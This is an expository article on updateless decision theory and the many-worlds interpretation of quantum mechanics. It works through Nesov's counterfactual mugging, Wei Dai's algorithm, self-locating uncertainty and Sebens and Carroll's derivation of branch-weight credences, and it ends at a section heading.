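# Updateless Decision Theory and Quantum Branching

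## Updateless agents and branching worlds

Updateless decision theory is a theory of rational choice in which an agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every observation it might make. The agent picks the policy that does best by its prior weights, the weights it gave to the various possibilities before it observed anything, and follows that policy whatever it then observes. According to the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of a quantum measurement occurs, each in a different branch of the world. If a measurement has two possible results and an agent sees one, the other has also occurred, in a branch the agent cannot reach. It is unclear what the agent has learned from seeing its result, or whether it should act differently because of it.

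### The counterfactual mugging

Much of the discussion of updateless agents starts from a case in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post by Vladimir Nesov (2009) on the web forum LessWrong. Omega, an honest being that reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay the $100 after tails. The agent learns of this arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, and will never meet Omega again.

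Seen from before the toss, a policy of paying looks very good:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

A policy of refusing to pay is worth $0, because Omega gives the agent nothing after heads and the agent gives Omega nothing after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing.

If the agent had known about the game in advance, it could have committed itself to paying. In Nesov's example, it signs a contract with a third party and forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega, so paying is cheaper than refusing even after the coin lands tails. Nesov rules this out by having the agent learn of the game too late, so any commitment to pay has to come from the agent's own way of reasoning.

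Readers of the post disagreed about what that reasoning should be. One, who argued for paying, imagined that the coin had landed the other way and Omega explained that it would have handed over $10,000 had it not predicted a refusal. Anyone in that position would wish to be the sort of person who pays, this reader argued, and heads was as likely as tails. Another reader replied that the coin has already landed, the game will not repeat, and the $100 buys nothing. They disagree about whether to calculate from before the toss or after it, though neither disputes the other's arithmetic.

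An updating agent does the sum from after the toss. It conditions on what it observes, which here is that Omega has asked for money, something Omega does only after tails:

P(heads | asked) = (0.5 × 0) / (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) = 0

With heads at zero, the $10,000 drops out of the calculation, paying is worth −$100, and the agent refuses.

An updateless agent skips that step. It keeps a weight of 0.5 on heads, compares the two policies, finds that $4,950 beats $0, and pays. It uses the observation "tails" only to look up which act its policy assigns to tails. The formal theory replaces the person and her observations with a program and its inputs. The agent would refuse to pay if Omega asked for $100 after tails and offered nothing after heads, because a policy of paying would then be worth −$50. It pays in Nesov's case because Omega's payment after heads depends on what the agent would do after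 tails.

Another reader of the post showed how much the case for paying depends on the prior by imagining a rival predictor, No-mega, that asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega, a policy of paying is worth (1 − p) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth p × $10,000. Paying is therefore better only if p is below about a third. One commenter guessed that the two beings are about equally likely to exist, which would favour refusing. Someone replied that the problem stipulates Omega and does not mention No-mega, so there is no reason to give No-mega that much weight. That seems right as a reading of the puzzle, but an updateless agent must still consider No-mega after meeting Omega, while an updating agent can ignore it.

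### Superposition, decoherence and branches

The discussion so far applies to any kind of coin Omega tosses. Understanding what changes with a quantum coin requires a little physics.

A quantum system can be in a superposition, a state that is a sum of other states. Each term in the sum has a number attached, its amplitude, which can be negative (and in general complex). The two-slit experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Role of Decoherence in Quantum Mechanics* (2003) uses as its main example, shows why physicists need such states. An experimenter sends electrons through a screen with two narrow slits and records where they land on a second screen. If each electron simply went through one slit or the other, the chance of its landing at a given spot would be the chance of getting there through the left slit plus the chance of getting there through the right. In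 general that sum gives the wrong answer. The amplitudes for the two routes add first, and only then does one square the total to get a probability:

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

The last piece, 2ab, is the interference term. If a is 0.3 and b is −0.3, the separate squares add up to 0.18, but the square of the sum is zero. No electrons land at that spot, although some would if either slit were open alone.

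Suppose a device measures a particle and shows "heads" or "tails", and the particle's state has an amplitude of about 0.95 for heads and about 0.32 for tails, whose squares are 0.9 and 0.1. The Schrödinger equation, which describes how quantum states change over time, acts on each term of a sum separately. So when the device measures the particle and a person reads the device, the result is again a sum. In one term, the particle is in its heads state, the device shows heads, and the person sees heads. In the other term, all three correspond to tails.

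Nobody has ever experienced being in such a sum. Textbooks deal with this by adding a postulate that measurement collapses the state to one of the terms, with a probability equal to that term's squared amplitude (the Born rule). Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, sets this postulate apart from the rest of the theory as the usual source of trouble. For the device above, the Born rule gives a probability of 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails.

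In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed dropping the collapse and keeping the rest of quantum theory. Both terms then survive, as do both versions of the person. Blackshaw and Franklin (2026), in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, point to survey evidence that physicists favour this view by a wide margin over the other interpretations that treat quantum theory as a description of reality. They also describe it as philosophically controversial, and the question of what an updateless agent should make of its branch is mostly about what follows if Everett was right.

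If both terms are there, decoherence explains why people never notice them interfering the way the electron's two routes do. Light and air molecules bounce off a device showing heads differently from one showing tails, so the surroundings soon end up in very different states in the two terms. Chua and Chen (2023), in *Decoherence, Branching, and the Born Rule in a Mixed-State Everettian Multiverse*, give the standard calculation. The interference term is multiplied by the overlap between the two states of the surroundings, which shrinks exponentially with time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decoherence, for a speck of dust a ten-thousandth of a millimetre in radius, floating in air, interference over a distance of 10⁻¹² centimetres (about a ten-thousandth of the width of an atom) is suppressed in a nanosecond.

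A branch is a part of the quantum state that behaves like a separate classical world because decoherence has suppressed its interference with the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002), written by the physicist Lev Vaidman and last revised in June 2026, concedes that branches are not sharply defined and that there is no exact moment at which a world splits, but argues that a definition good enough for all practical purposes is sufficient. Decoherence also does less than people sometimes claim. It stops the heads term and the tails term from affecting each other but removes neither, and Everett added the claim that both are real.

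The weight of a branch is its squared amplitude, so the device produces a heads branch of weight 0.9 and a tails branch of weight 0.1. Vaidman calls this weight the "measure of existence", but he stresses that nobody can feel it, so life in the tails branch is as vivid as life in the heads branch.

The weight of a group of branches also differs from the number of sequences it contains. Ten tosses of the 0.9/0.1 coin have 1,024 possible sequences of results, each of which occurs in some branch. Only 56 of them, about 5.5 per cent, contain eight or more heads, but those 56 carry 93 per cent of the total weight. Weighting all sequences equally would give an expected count of about five heads. The Born rule predicts about nine, and its success in experiments of this general kind is the reason for taking the weights seriously.

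It remains puzzling why the weights should act like probabilities, and Ridley divides the puzzle into two problems. The incoherence problem is that every outcome occurs for certain, so there seems to be nothing for a probability to be about. The quantitative problem is why the probability should be the squared amplitude rather than another number. Vaidman's argument about the quantitative problem can be applied to the example. Suppose the people in the heads branch make a further, irrelevant measurement that splits their branch into nine branches of weight 0.1 each. There are now ten branches of equal weight, nine of them with heads, so heads gets probability nine tenths. This argument assumes that branches of equal weight deserve equal probability and that the extra splitting changes nothing that matters.

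Chua and Chen identify two main approaches to explaining what the probability is about. Some physicists and philosophers derive it from the betting preferences a rational agent would have when facing a split. Others derive it from the agent's uncertainty about which branch it is in. Blackshaw and Franklin call the matter "strongly contested".

In Omega's game, an agent can use branch weights in place of probabilities. If Omega tosses the 0.9/0.1 coin, a policy of paying is worth 0.9 × $10,000 − 0.1 × $100 = $8,990. If the weights are reversed, with heads at 0.1, it is worth $910. Paying remains the better policy until the weight of heads falls below about one per cent. The arithmetic is the same as before, but its meaning has changed, because an agent that pays now both gains $10,000 and loses $100, in different branches.

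### Three kinds of ignorance

An agent's ignorance of how a coin will land, or has landed, can take different forms depending on the kind of coin.

A deterministic coin lands the same way in practically all branches, though the agent could not foresee the result. An ordinary toss is like this if the flick of the thumb and the air in the room determine how the coin lands. The agent does not know whether the actual world is one where the coin lands heads or one where it lands tails, and only one of these possible worlds exists. If it is tails, nobody receives $10,000, except perhaps in branches of negligible weight. Nesov specified a coin like this in a postscript, to make paying as hard as possible to justify.

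Someone can also know everything about the world and still not know where in it she is. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty and have argued for it mostly by example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells the best-known examples. In David Lewis's, two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. In John Perry's, an amnesiac named Rudolf Lingens is lost in the library at Stanford. He can read his own biography and a detailed account of the library without learning that the biography is his or that he is in that library.

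A quantum coin, whose two results occur in different branches if Everett was right, can put a person in the same position. In Vaidman's version, an experimenter takes a sleeping pill, and while she sleeps her colleagues make a quantum measurement and move her to room A or room B depending on the result. She wakes with her eyes shut. Even if she knows the complete quantum state, including that there is a version of her in each room, she can still learn which room she is in by opening her eyes.

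However, she is ignorant only after the split. Before it, on Vaidman's account, "which one will I be?" has no answer for her to be ignorant of, because she will correspond to both. In the mugging, $4,950 is an ordinary expected value if the coin is deterministic, an average over possibilities of which only one will come true. With an evenly weighted quantum coin, it is a weighted sum over two outcomes that will both happen, and anyone who relies on it needs to explain why the weights should enter the sum in that way.

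A logical coin is an unknown mathematical fact used in place of a coin toss. For example, Omega might look up the trillionth digit of pi and count an odd digit as tails. An agent that does not know the digit lacks only the result of a calculation. It is not missing a fact about which world is actual or about its own location, because the digit is the same in every possible world and in every branch. If the digit is odd, the case in which Omega pays out on an even digit contradicts arithmetic, so an updateless agent that gives this case a weight of 0.5 is giving weight to something impossible.

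### What "tails obtained" could mean

Suppose that Omega tosses a quantum coin with equal weights. In one branch, it asks an agent for $100. In the other, it uses its prediction to decide whether to pay an agent with the same memories up to the toss. The agent in the first branch looks at the coin and reports that it landed tails. This report could mean at least three things.

It could be a claim that, in the world as a whole, the coin landed tails and did not land heads. If Everett was right, that claim is false, because a full description of the world includes both results. An agent that ruled out the heads branch as unreal would then be mistaken about physics.

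It could be a claim about the agent's location, "I am in the tails branch," which is true if the agent in the tails branch makes it and false if the agent in the heads branch does. On this reading the agent has learned something real, even though it hasn't ruled out any possible description of the world. Lewis's god would similarly learn something if he discovered that he was the one on the tallest mountain.

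Alternatively, there may be no further fact. The full description already contains an agent in the tails branch who sees tails and an agent in the heads branch who sees heads. It is trivial that the agent in the tails branch sees tails, just as Vaidman remarks that, of his own two successors, the one in world A observes A with probability 1. Adding "and I am that one" may express a point of view without stating anything that the description left out.

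An updating agent records that tails obtained by moving its weight on heads to zero, whichever reading is correct. An updateless agent keeps weights of 0.5 on heads and 0.5 on tails in both branches. Inspecting the weights alone would not reveal which branch the agent is in, so it can seem that nothing in the agent represents the fact that tails obtained.

After a deterministic coin toss, a critic can say that the agent's probability of 0.5 is out of date. This criticism is harder to make about a quantum coin, because the correct branch weights are still 0.5 and 0.5 after the toss. The agent has no beliefs about the physics to revise, so if it is missing anything, it must be a belief about which branch it is in.

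The missing belief, if there is one, also does not show up in ordinary bets. Suppose a bookmaker in each branch offers a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if the buyer is in the tails branch, and sells it even after the buyer has seen the coin. By the prior weights, always buying is worth −10 cents, never buying is worth nothing, and buying only on seeing tails is worth 20 cents. The updateless agent therefore buys only in the tails branch, just as an agent certain of its location would. Its two versions follow the same policy but feed different observations into it. One can hold that knowing one's branch consists of nothing more than this, or that the agent is merely imitating a belief it ought to have. The choice between these positions can affect how much money an agent gives up in the mugging. There, the updateless agent gives up $100 in the tails branch for the sake of $10,000 in the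 heads branch, while an agent that acted on the belief "I am in the tails branch" might well not.

Three views differ on how the agent should respond to seeing tails. On the updateless view, one policy covers all branches and seeing tails only determines which part of it the agent carries out, so the agent pays. On the updating view, seeing tails resolves the agent's self-locating uncertainty, and the agent should choose using the beliefs it then has. In *Why Probability in Quantum Mechanics is Given by the Wave Function Squared*, the physicist Sean Carroll says this uncertainty begins when the branches split. On the caring view, branch weights are caring weights, which measure how much the agent cares about what happens in each branch, so whether it pays depends on how much it still cares about the heads branch after seeing tails.

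## The updateless view, on which one policy serves all branches

Nesov's puzzle showed LessWrong readers a case in which it seemed better not to update, but it didn't include a general procedure for deciding that way. Wei Dai proposed one the same year in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai credited Nesov with the idea of keeping the original probabilities and claimed only to have restated it in a form that was easier to follow. The procedure later became known as updateless decision theory.

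### Dai's algorithm

Dai asks the reader to imagine being a computer program that has to make a decision. The program can access its own source code, S, and a string of bits, X, which records all its memories and sensory inputs. It has to return another string, Y, as its decision. Answering "Run S" doesn't settle what to return, because the question is what S should be.

To compare outputs, the program works out what would follow if S returned Y on input X. Any other program that calls S with input X will receive Y, and what it does next may depend on that. A program that never calls S is also affected if it always gives the same answers as S, because fixing the output of S then fixes that program's output too. Dai calls these wider effects logical consequences. Omega's prediction can be one of them, since Omega does not need to run the agent's code if its method reliably reaches the same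 answer.

Updateless decision theory also represents the physical world as a program, P, which calls S wherever the agent has a decision to make. An agent that is unsure which program describes its world considers a list of them, P1, P2, P3 and so on. A program's execution history is the complete record of what happens when it runs, so E1 is a history of P1 and E2 is a history of P2. A utility function U represents the agent's preferences by assigning a number to each whole list of histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩.

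The agent will often be unsure how these programs would run if S returned Y. Dai therefore gives it a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that assigns probabilities to the possible lists of histories for each Y. He does not explain how the subroutine works, and he counts reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the whole calculation in one line, with M for the mathematical intuition and E for a list of histories:

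EU_X(Y) = the sum, over all E, of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

The agent returns whichever Y makes this sum largest. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if S returned Y on receiving X. Because this probability is not conditioned on X having happened, a program that never feeds X to S still counts toward the sum.

If the agent's preferences about one world do not depend on what happens in another, U is a weighted sum, p1 × u1(E1) + p2 × u2(E2) + … The weights then work the same way as prior probabilities, even for someone who interprets them as how much the agent cares about each world.

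### Running the mugging

Dai's program for the counterfactual mugging has Omega ask for money after heads. With heads and tails exchanged to match Nesov's version, it comes to this:

```
World(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin is tails and S("tails") is "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin is heads and Predict(S, "tails") is "pay":
        balance = balance + 10,000
```

Suppose the predictor never errs. If S returns "pay" on the input "tails", the tails run ends with a balance of $0 and the heads run with $10,100. If S returns "refuse", both runs end with $100.

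Pay: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050

Refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

Paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing, as in Nesov's version, so the agent pays. Dai needs only a predictor that is sufficiently more likely to predict payment if S would pay than if S would refuse, not a perfect one. If Omega predicts payment with probability q for an agent that would pay and r for an agent that would refuse, paying is worth $50 + $5,000q and refusing is worth $100 + $5,000r. Even a very weak predictor is therefore enough with these sums, since paying is better whenever q exceeds r by more than one percentage point.

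An updating agent could use the same program, but after seeing tails it would set the weight of heads to zero and renormalise the remaining weights so that they add up to one. The updateless agent keeps the original weights.

The agent can still leave some worlds out of the sum. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.2 to a world without Omega, where its balance stays at $100, and 0.4 to each of the two runs above. The world without Omega adds $20 to the value of either choice. Paying totals $4,060 and refusing $100 with that world included, or $4,040 and $80 without it, so paying is ahead by $3,960 either way. Dai lets the agent ignore any program that never calls S with the input X and does not depend on what S would return. The heads run never calls S with "tails", but its ending depends on Omega's prediction of what S would return, so the agent has to count it.

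Most decisions involve nothing like Omega's prediction, and in those cases updating is a harmless shortcut. If Omega paid nothing after heads, the heads run would end the same way under both policies, so ignoring it could not change how the policies rank. One commenter under Dai's post suggested that Bayesian updating may be only an approximation, valid where the agent's actions satisfy certain independence conditions. Dai gives an example with coloured balls in an urn where his algorithm reproduces ordinary Bayesian predictions.

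Some defenders of closely related theories deny that an agent who follows them ever turns down a sure gain. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will take a man dying in the desert to the city only if the driver predicts that the man will pay $10,000 on arrival. At the cash machine, the man seems free to keep his money. The defenders answer that, if the driver is accurate, a man who would not pay never reaches the city, so keeping the money there is not one of his options. This answer does not apply to the mugging, because Omega asks for $100 after tails whatever it has predicted, and people who refuse keep their $100. The case for paying Omega therefore depends on the weight the agent still gives to heads.

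### The observation as an input

An updateless agent can keep its prior weights and still use what it sees, as it does when it buys the bookmaker's ticket only after seeing tails. In Dai's notation, the observation is X, the input that the world program passes to S, and it determines which entry of the policy the agent carries out. In the mugging, for example, an agent whose policy is to pay after tails pays nothing after heads. But the agent sums over the same worlds whatever it observes. Dai's original algorithm, UDT1, works out only the entry for the input it has received, while a later correction, UDT1.1, chooses the whole policy at once. Both versions pay in the mugging, because only the entry for tails affects the result.

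### A compact statement

A toy version of the theory, simple updateless decision theory or SUDT, strips out the source code and the mathematical intuition. It has a set of possible worlds ω with prior probabilities P(ω), a set of situations in which the agent may have to act, and a set of available acts for each situation. A policy π assigns an act to every situation. An outcome function o(ω, π) gives the result of following π in the world ω, and u gives the utility of that result. The agent chooses the policy with the greatest value, where

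Value of π = the sum, over all ω, of P(ω) × u(o(ω, π))

The outcome in a world depends on the whole policy, not just on the act the agent performs in that world, so the policy's entry for tails can affect the outcome in the heads world. The formalism does not mark which situations an agent actually experiences in which world. SUDT's inventor concedes that this omission hides the reason anyone might have for refusing to pay.

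The same person also applies the theory to a much harsher version of the mugging, in which Omega's coin lands tails only once in a thousand tosses. After tails, Omega lets the agent choose between a very good future for humanity and the destruction of the world. After heads, Omega brings about the good future only if it predicts that the agent would have chosen destruction after tails, and otherwise it destroys the world. If the good future has a utility of 1 and destruction a utility of 0, the policies compare as follows.

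| Policy after tails | Result after tails (probability 0.001) | Result after heads (probability 0.999) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the good future | Good future | Destruction | 0.001 |
| Choose destruction | Destruction | Good future | 0.999 |

After seeing tails, the updateless agent chooses destruction. If the coin were quantum, the agent would destroy its own branch, of weight 0.001, to benefit branches with a total weight of 0.999. Nesov's version, in which the agent loses $100, makes the view look easier to accept than it is.

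SUDT gives the same answer when the agent does not know which of several copies it is. Suppose Omega makes a million copies of the agent. Every copy wakes in a green room after tails, but only one does after heads, and the rest wake in red rooms. Each copy in a green room must press one of two buttons. The first button produces the good future after tails and destruction after heads, and the second does the reverse. An agent that considers itself equally likely to be any of the copies, and updates on the green room, multiplies its prior odds of 1 to 999 for tails by a million. It is then about 99.9 per cent sure of tails, so it presses the first button. SUDT treats "in a green room" as a single situation, in which the two buttons are worth 0.001 and 0.999, as before. The agent therefore presses the second button without having to consider which copy it is.

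A more recent restatement treats the theory as a search over programs. The agent looks for the policy that maximises Env(policy), where Env is a program that runs the world with that policy and returns a utility. A predictor is then a part of Env that calls the same policy, so the link between agent and predictor needs no separate explanation. On this account, people who think an agent can act against an accurate prediction are assuming some interruption between prediction and act, such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit in the agent's hardware. The restatement accounts for the predictor but does not resolve the dispute over the coin in the mugging. Env would have to run both the heads case and the tails case and average the results, and critics of the updateless view object to averaging after the agent has seen tails.

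### The two runs as quantum branches

With a deterministic coin, the two runs of Dai's program represent two possible worlds, only one of which is actual. If the coin is quantum and Everett was right, one world program has a single execution history that contains both branches. The weights of 0.5 then change from prior probabilities of two programs to part of the utility function, which values that history at half the balance in the heads branch plus half the balance in the tails branch. The totals are still $5,050 for paying and $100 for refusing.

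Holders of the view conclude that the physical status of the branches needs no separate treatment. This fits with how Dai arrived at the theory. He had been considering the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every mathematical structure exists physically, and he asked what consequences a choice could have in that case other than logical ones. An agent built to make choices in Tegmark's multiverse does not need a new rule for quantum branches. Dai suggests taking that multiverse as the default setting for decision theory, because nobody can rule it out and because an agent might care about mathematical structures even if they do not exist physically.

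An updateless agent needs to know how much each branch counts, and Dai's algorithm does not supply those weights. For the coin with weights of 0.9 for heads and 0.1 for tails, an agent that weights branches by squared amplitude assigns paying a value of $9,090, while an agent that weights the two branches equally assigns it $5,050. Both would pay Omega, but they would disagree about other bets, and only the agent that uses squared amplitudes would bet in line with the Born rule.

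Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* contains a similar case, commented under Dai's post that giving up the money is easier to justify if the coin is quantum, because the original probabilities then correspond to a real distribution of amplitude. But he argued for using the original probabilities even in mundane cases, so his argument doesn't depend on the other branch being real.

The quantum reading also invites the complaint that the person in the tails branch loses $100 so that somebody else can gain. An argument from side bets answers part of this complaint. Suppose the agent can bet on Omega's coin at even odds before the toss. An agent that will pay Omega bets $5,050 on tails. It then has $10,000 − $5,050 = $4,950 after heads and $5,050 − $100 = $4,950 after tails. An agent that will refuse and makes no bet gains nothing in either branch. If the refuser bets too, the payer can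 adjust its own bet to finish $4,950 ahead of the refuser in both branches. With the side bet, no version of the paying agent loses anything. However, the agent must know about the game before the toss, which Nesov's puzzle rules out. An updating agent with the same warning could also bind itself to pay and make the same bet. The argument shows that it is better to be someone who pays, but an updating agent can accept this and still refuse when Omega takes it by surprise.

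Whether an agent running Dai's algorithm pays depends on its preferences. Because the utility function covers everything in all the histories, it can express a preference about how branches compare. An agent that cares only about its worst-off branch compares losing nothing with losing $100 and refuses to pay, without having updated on anything. Preferences this broad may still be coherent. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026), which is not about updateless agents, offers a proof that utilities which count what would have happened, as well as what did, can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. These are the standard conditions under which preferences amount to maximising an expected utility. The proof includes the counterfactual results in the description of an outcome. An agent that still counts heads after seeing tails therefore need not be inconsistent,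 though the proof does not show that it should count heads.

### Whether there is a fact about which successor one is

In a further argument, a defender of a theory close to Dai's claims that an agent facing a split is not missing any fact about its location. Suppose someone has tossed a quantum coin and covered it with her hand. When she looks, she will have one successor who sees heads and another who sees tails. According to the argument, it makes no sense to ask which of them she is before she looks, because the two successors share a single past and nothing physical in that past marks her out as one rather than the other. Once she has looked, each successor can say "me" and refer only to herself. The same holds for a biased coin. If 99.99999 per cent of the weight goes to heads, there is a fact about the degree to which she becomes the person who sees heads, but still no fact about which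 successor she already is.

The argument treats physical duplicates the same way. Suppose two identical people sit in identical rooms ten light years apart. If one of them knew all the physical facts, she would find no further fact about which of the two she was. On this view, she is both of them, so when she waves, both bodies wave.

In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Sebens and Carroll (2014) hold instead that observers are uncertain of their own location from the time decoherence splits the branches until they register the result. In the example, the air and the hand around the coin split the branches long before the person looks. She then has a body in each branch, and the two have so far noticed the same things. The two sides disagree over whether to count her as one person or two at that stage. The defender of the no-further-fact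 argument counts one, because he identifies a person with a pattern rather than with a particular body.

Even if he is right, the argument applies only until the agent looks at the result. The agent in the mugging has already seen tails, and on this argument "I am the one who saw tails" then picks out one successor and not the other. To extend the argument past that point, its proponent distinguishes a person from the decision procedure she follows. The person who has seen tails exists only in the tails branch, but her procedure for deciding what to do after tails also matters in the heads branch, where Omega reasons about it to make its prediction. Some holders of the updateless view say that the agent is this procedure. Since there is only one such procedure, the agent cannot be unsure which copy it is, only how its output affects the world.

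A philosopher who discussed the argument with its proponent replied that he identifies with his full self, and he expected the rest of the dispute to become a debate about how best to talk. He seems right about the word "I". Using it to refer to the procedure does not by itself give the person in the tails branch a reason to pay $100.

### Whether the agent knows its branch

Questions about personal identity aside, a critic can still object that the updateless agent is missing a belief. Gao (2026) describes an observer who, like Vaidman's sleeper, knows the exact quantum state of the universe but not which branch she is in. If such an observer is possible, the updateless agent seems to lack what she learns when she looks.

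Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then developing his own timeless decision theory, raised a related worry under Dai's post. He thought that self-consistency might force him to accept Dai's algorithm, but he could not yet see how to interpret its behaviour in terms of belief. In his example, if a coin lands tails, the agent wakes in a red room. If it lands heads, one copy of the agent wakes in a red room and a googolplex of copies wake in green rooms. An agent that regarded itself as a random one of the copies, and found itself in a red room, would be almost certain of tails. Dai's agent bets as though tails had a probability of one half, because exactly one copy makes the bet in a red room whichever way the coin lands.

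Yudkowsky saw two ways to take this result. One was that the agent's bets match those of an updating agent that accepts the self-indication assumption, which favours possible worlds in proportion to the number of observers they contain. The other was to give up reasoning about one's location altogether. A commenter in the same discussion was willing to do this, and wrote that there would be no posterior probability of heads, only a share of what matters that the agent's decisions could affect.

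An agent that gives up that probability can still tell which branch it is in. Dai's agent registers tails but does not discard heads. Its input X contains everything it has seen, and it searches the world programs for every place where they call S with that input. In the mugging, it finds such a place in the tails run and none in the heads run. This finding is very close to "I am in the tails branch", and the agent has to work it out before it can choose.

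As McAllister points out, once an agent that uses UDT1.1 has found the best policy and remembers it, it has no further expected-utility calculations to do. It could then act by looking up "tails" in a table, and few people would say that a table has beliefs. But this is only one way to build the agent, and the theory doesn't prevent an updateless agent from also keeping ordinary updated beliefs. SUDT's inventor allows for this, and accepts that updated probabilities may be right for satisfying curiosity about the world even when they are wrong for deciding what to do.

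An updateless agent can hand Omega $100 while knowing that it is in the tails branch, just as someone can pay up after losing a bet without doubting that she lost. The critic could insist that anyone who really believed she was in the tails branch would stop counting what happens in the heads branch. But this relies on the inference from "I am in the tails branch" to "only the tails branch should count in my decision". The updateless agent rejects only that inference, and the critic has to argue for it.

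## The updating view, on which you learn which branch you are in

An updating agent treats "I am in the tails branch" as an ordinary discovery. Before looking, it did not know which branch it was in, and now that it does, it should act on that knowledge. With a quantum coin, this makes sense only if the agent was ignorant of something before it looked, even though it knew that both results would occur.

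### Uncertainty before and after the split

The philosopher Simon Saunders held that the uncertainty starts before the split. Suppose Alice is about to toss a quantum coin and knows that one successor will see heads and another will see tails. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* recounts that Saunders distinguished three possibilities in 1998: Alice will become neither successor, both of them, or just one. It is hard to believe that she will become neither, because each successor will remember her life and carry on with her plans. The idea that she will become both doesn't help her decide what to expect, because nobody will see heads and tails together. That leaves just one, and since Alice cannot tell which, Saunders concluded that she should be uncertain.

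It is hard to say what would make one successor the right one. David Lewis's view of personal identity offers an answer, in which two people shared Alice's past and the coin only separates them. Alice is already one of the two but does not know which. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* objects that this requires a fact about who she is beyond all the physical and psychological facts. Sebens and Carroll leave room for such accounts but do not rely on them. They think Alice has nothing to be uncertain about before the toss, because she knows everything that will happen.

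They rely instead on ignorance after the split, like that of Vaidman's sleeper. They argue that no sleeping pill is necessary, because decoherence in a realistic measuring device at room temperature takes less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, whereas a brain needs tens of milliseconds to process a thought. In the meantime there are two Alices, and neither knows the result. This period is too short for Alice to work out any odds, but she can work out later what she ought to have believed during it.

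Whether there are two Alices in that moment depends on how one describes branching. Her part of the quantum state has not changed yet, so one can write the whole state as one Alice multiplied by a sum of two results, or as a sum of two terms with an Alice in each, just as a(b + c) equals ab + ac. Sebens and Carroll adopt the description with two Alices, in which the whole world splits whenever any part of it does. They accept that people on Earth are then almost certainly splitting all the time because of events in the Andromeda galaxy. They find it arbitrary to say instead that Alice splits only when her own state does, because that depends on where one draws the boundary around a system.

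### From ignorance to branch weights

If Alice can be unsure which branch she is in, she needs a way to decide how confident to be in each. One option is to count copies of herself. In an example by the philosopher Adam Elga, Dr Evil learns that philosophers on Earth have built a perfect replica of his moon base, with a perfect duplicate of him inside. Elga holds that Dr Evil should be only 50 per cent confident that he is the one on the moon.

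Sebens and Carroll argue against assigning probabilities by counting quantum branches. Suppose Alice tosses a quantum coin whose two branches have equal weight, and keeps her eyes shut. If it lands heads, a machine elsewhere tosses another evenly weighted quantum coin. Before the machine acts there are two branches, so counting gives tails a probability of one half. Afterwards there are two heads branches, each with a weight of 0.25, and one tails branch with a weight of 0.5, so counting gives tails one third. Nothing has happened to Alice or her coin in the meantime, so it is hard to see why she should have become less confident of tails.

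They turn this thought into the Epistemic Separability Principle. Under this principle, when several observers have identical experiences, Alice's credence (her degree of belief) that she is a particular one of them should depend only on the parts of the world where those observers might be, as long as there are no further copies of her elsewhere. After she makes a measurement, her credence in a result should depend only on the joint state of herself and the device that displays it. That joint state includes the weights of its branches.

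For two equal branches, the derivation uses a coin display, which shows heads or tails, and a card display, which shows a heart or a diamond. An engineer can wire the card display in two ways.

| | Heads branch (weight 0.5) | Tails branch (weight 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring A | Heart | Diamond |
| Wiring B | Diamond | Heart |

Alice has not looked at either display. The argument then runs as follows:

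1. The joint state of Alice and the coin display is the same under both wirings, so P(tails) under A equals P(tails) under B.
2. The joint state of Alice and the card display is also the same under both wirings, so P(heart) under A equals P(heart) under B.
3. Under A, the heart is in the heads branch, so P(heads) equals P(heart). Under B, the heart is in the tails branch, so P(tails) equals P(heart).
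4. Putting these together, P(heads) under A = P(heart) under A = P(heart) under B = P(tails) under B = P(tails) under A.

Heads and tails should therefore get equal credence, one half each. Step 2 depends on the equal weights. If heads had a weight of 0.9, the heart would have a weight of 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B. The joint states would then differ, and the principle would not justify the step.

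The argument also covers unequal weights. Suppose a coin has a weight of two thirds for heads. Sebens and Carroll add displays whose symbols divide the heads branch into two branches of weight one third each, making three equal branches. They then rewire the displays so that a symbol from one of the heads branches appears in the tails branch instead, and repeat the argument above. Each branch gets credence one third, so heads gets two thirds. By the principle, Alice's credence in heads cannot depend on whether the extra displays exist, so it is also two thirds without them. Here one principle implies both of the separate assumptions that Vaidman's argument about the 0.9/0.1 coin needed.

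Sebens and Carroll call the derivation provisional. They exclude changes that create new copies of Alice outside the parts of the world under consideration, but the machine's coin toss also increases the number of Alices. They think the cases differ because she need not give any of the new quantum copies a credence of zero, but they grant that the change could matter.

A stronger version of the principle covers agents with several copies in one branch. Suppose Alice sleeps through a quantum coin toss whose outcomes have equal weight. After tails she wakes only on Monday. After heads she wakes on Monday, loses her memory of the day, and wakes again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she should assign credence one third to each of the three possible awakenings, so her credence in heads should be two thirds even though heads has weight one half. In general, an agent's credence in being a given observer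 should be proportional to the weight of that observer's branch. If Omega had used a quantum coin in the case of the million copies, an agent in a green room who followed this rule would be almost certain of tails and would press the button that an updateless agent rejects.

### Bets that successors stop endorsing

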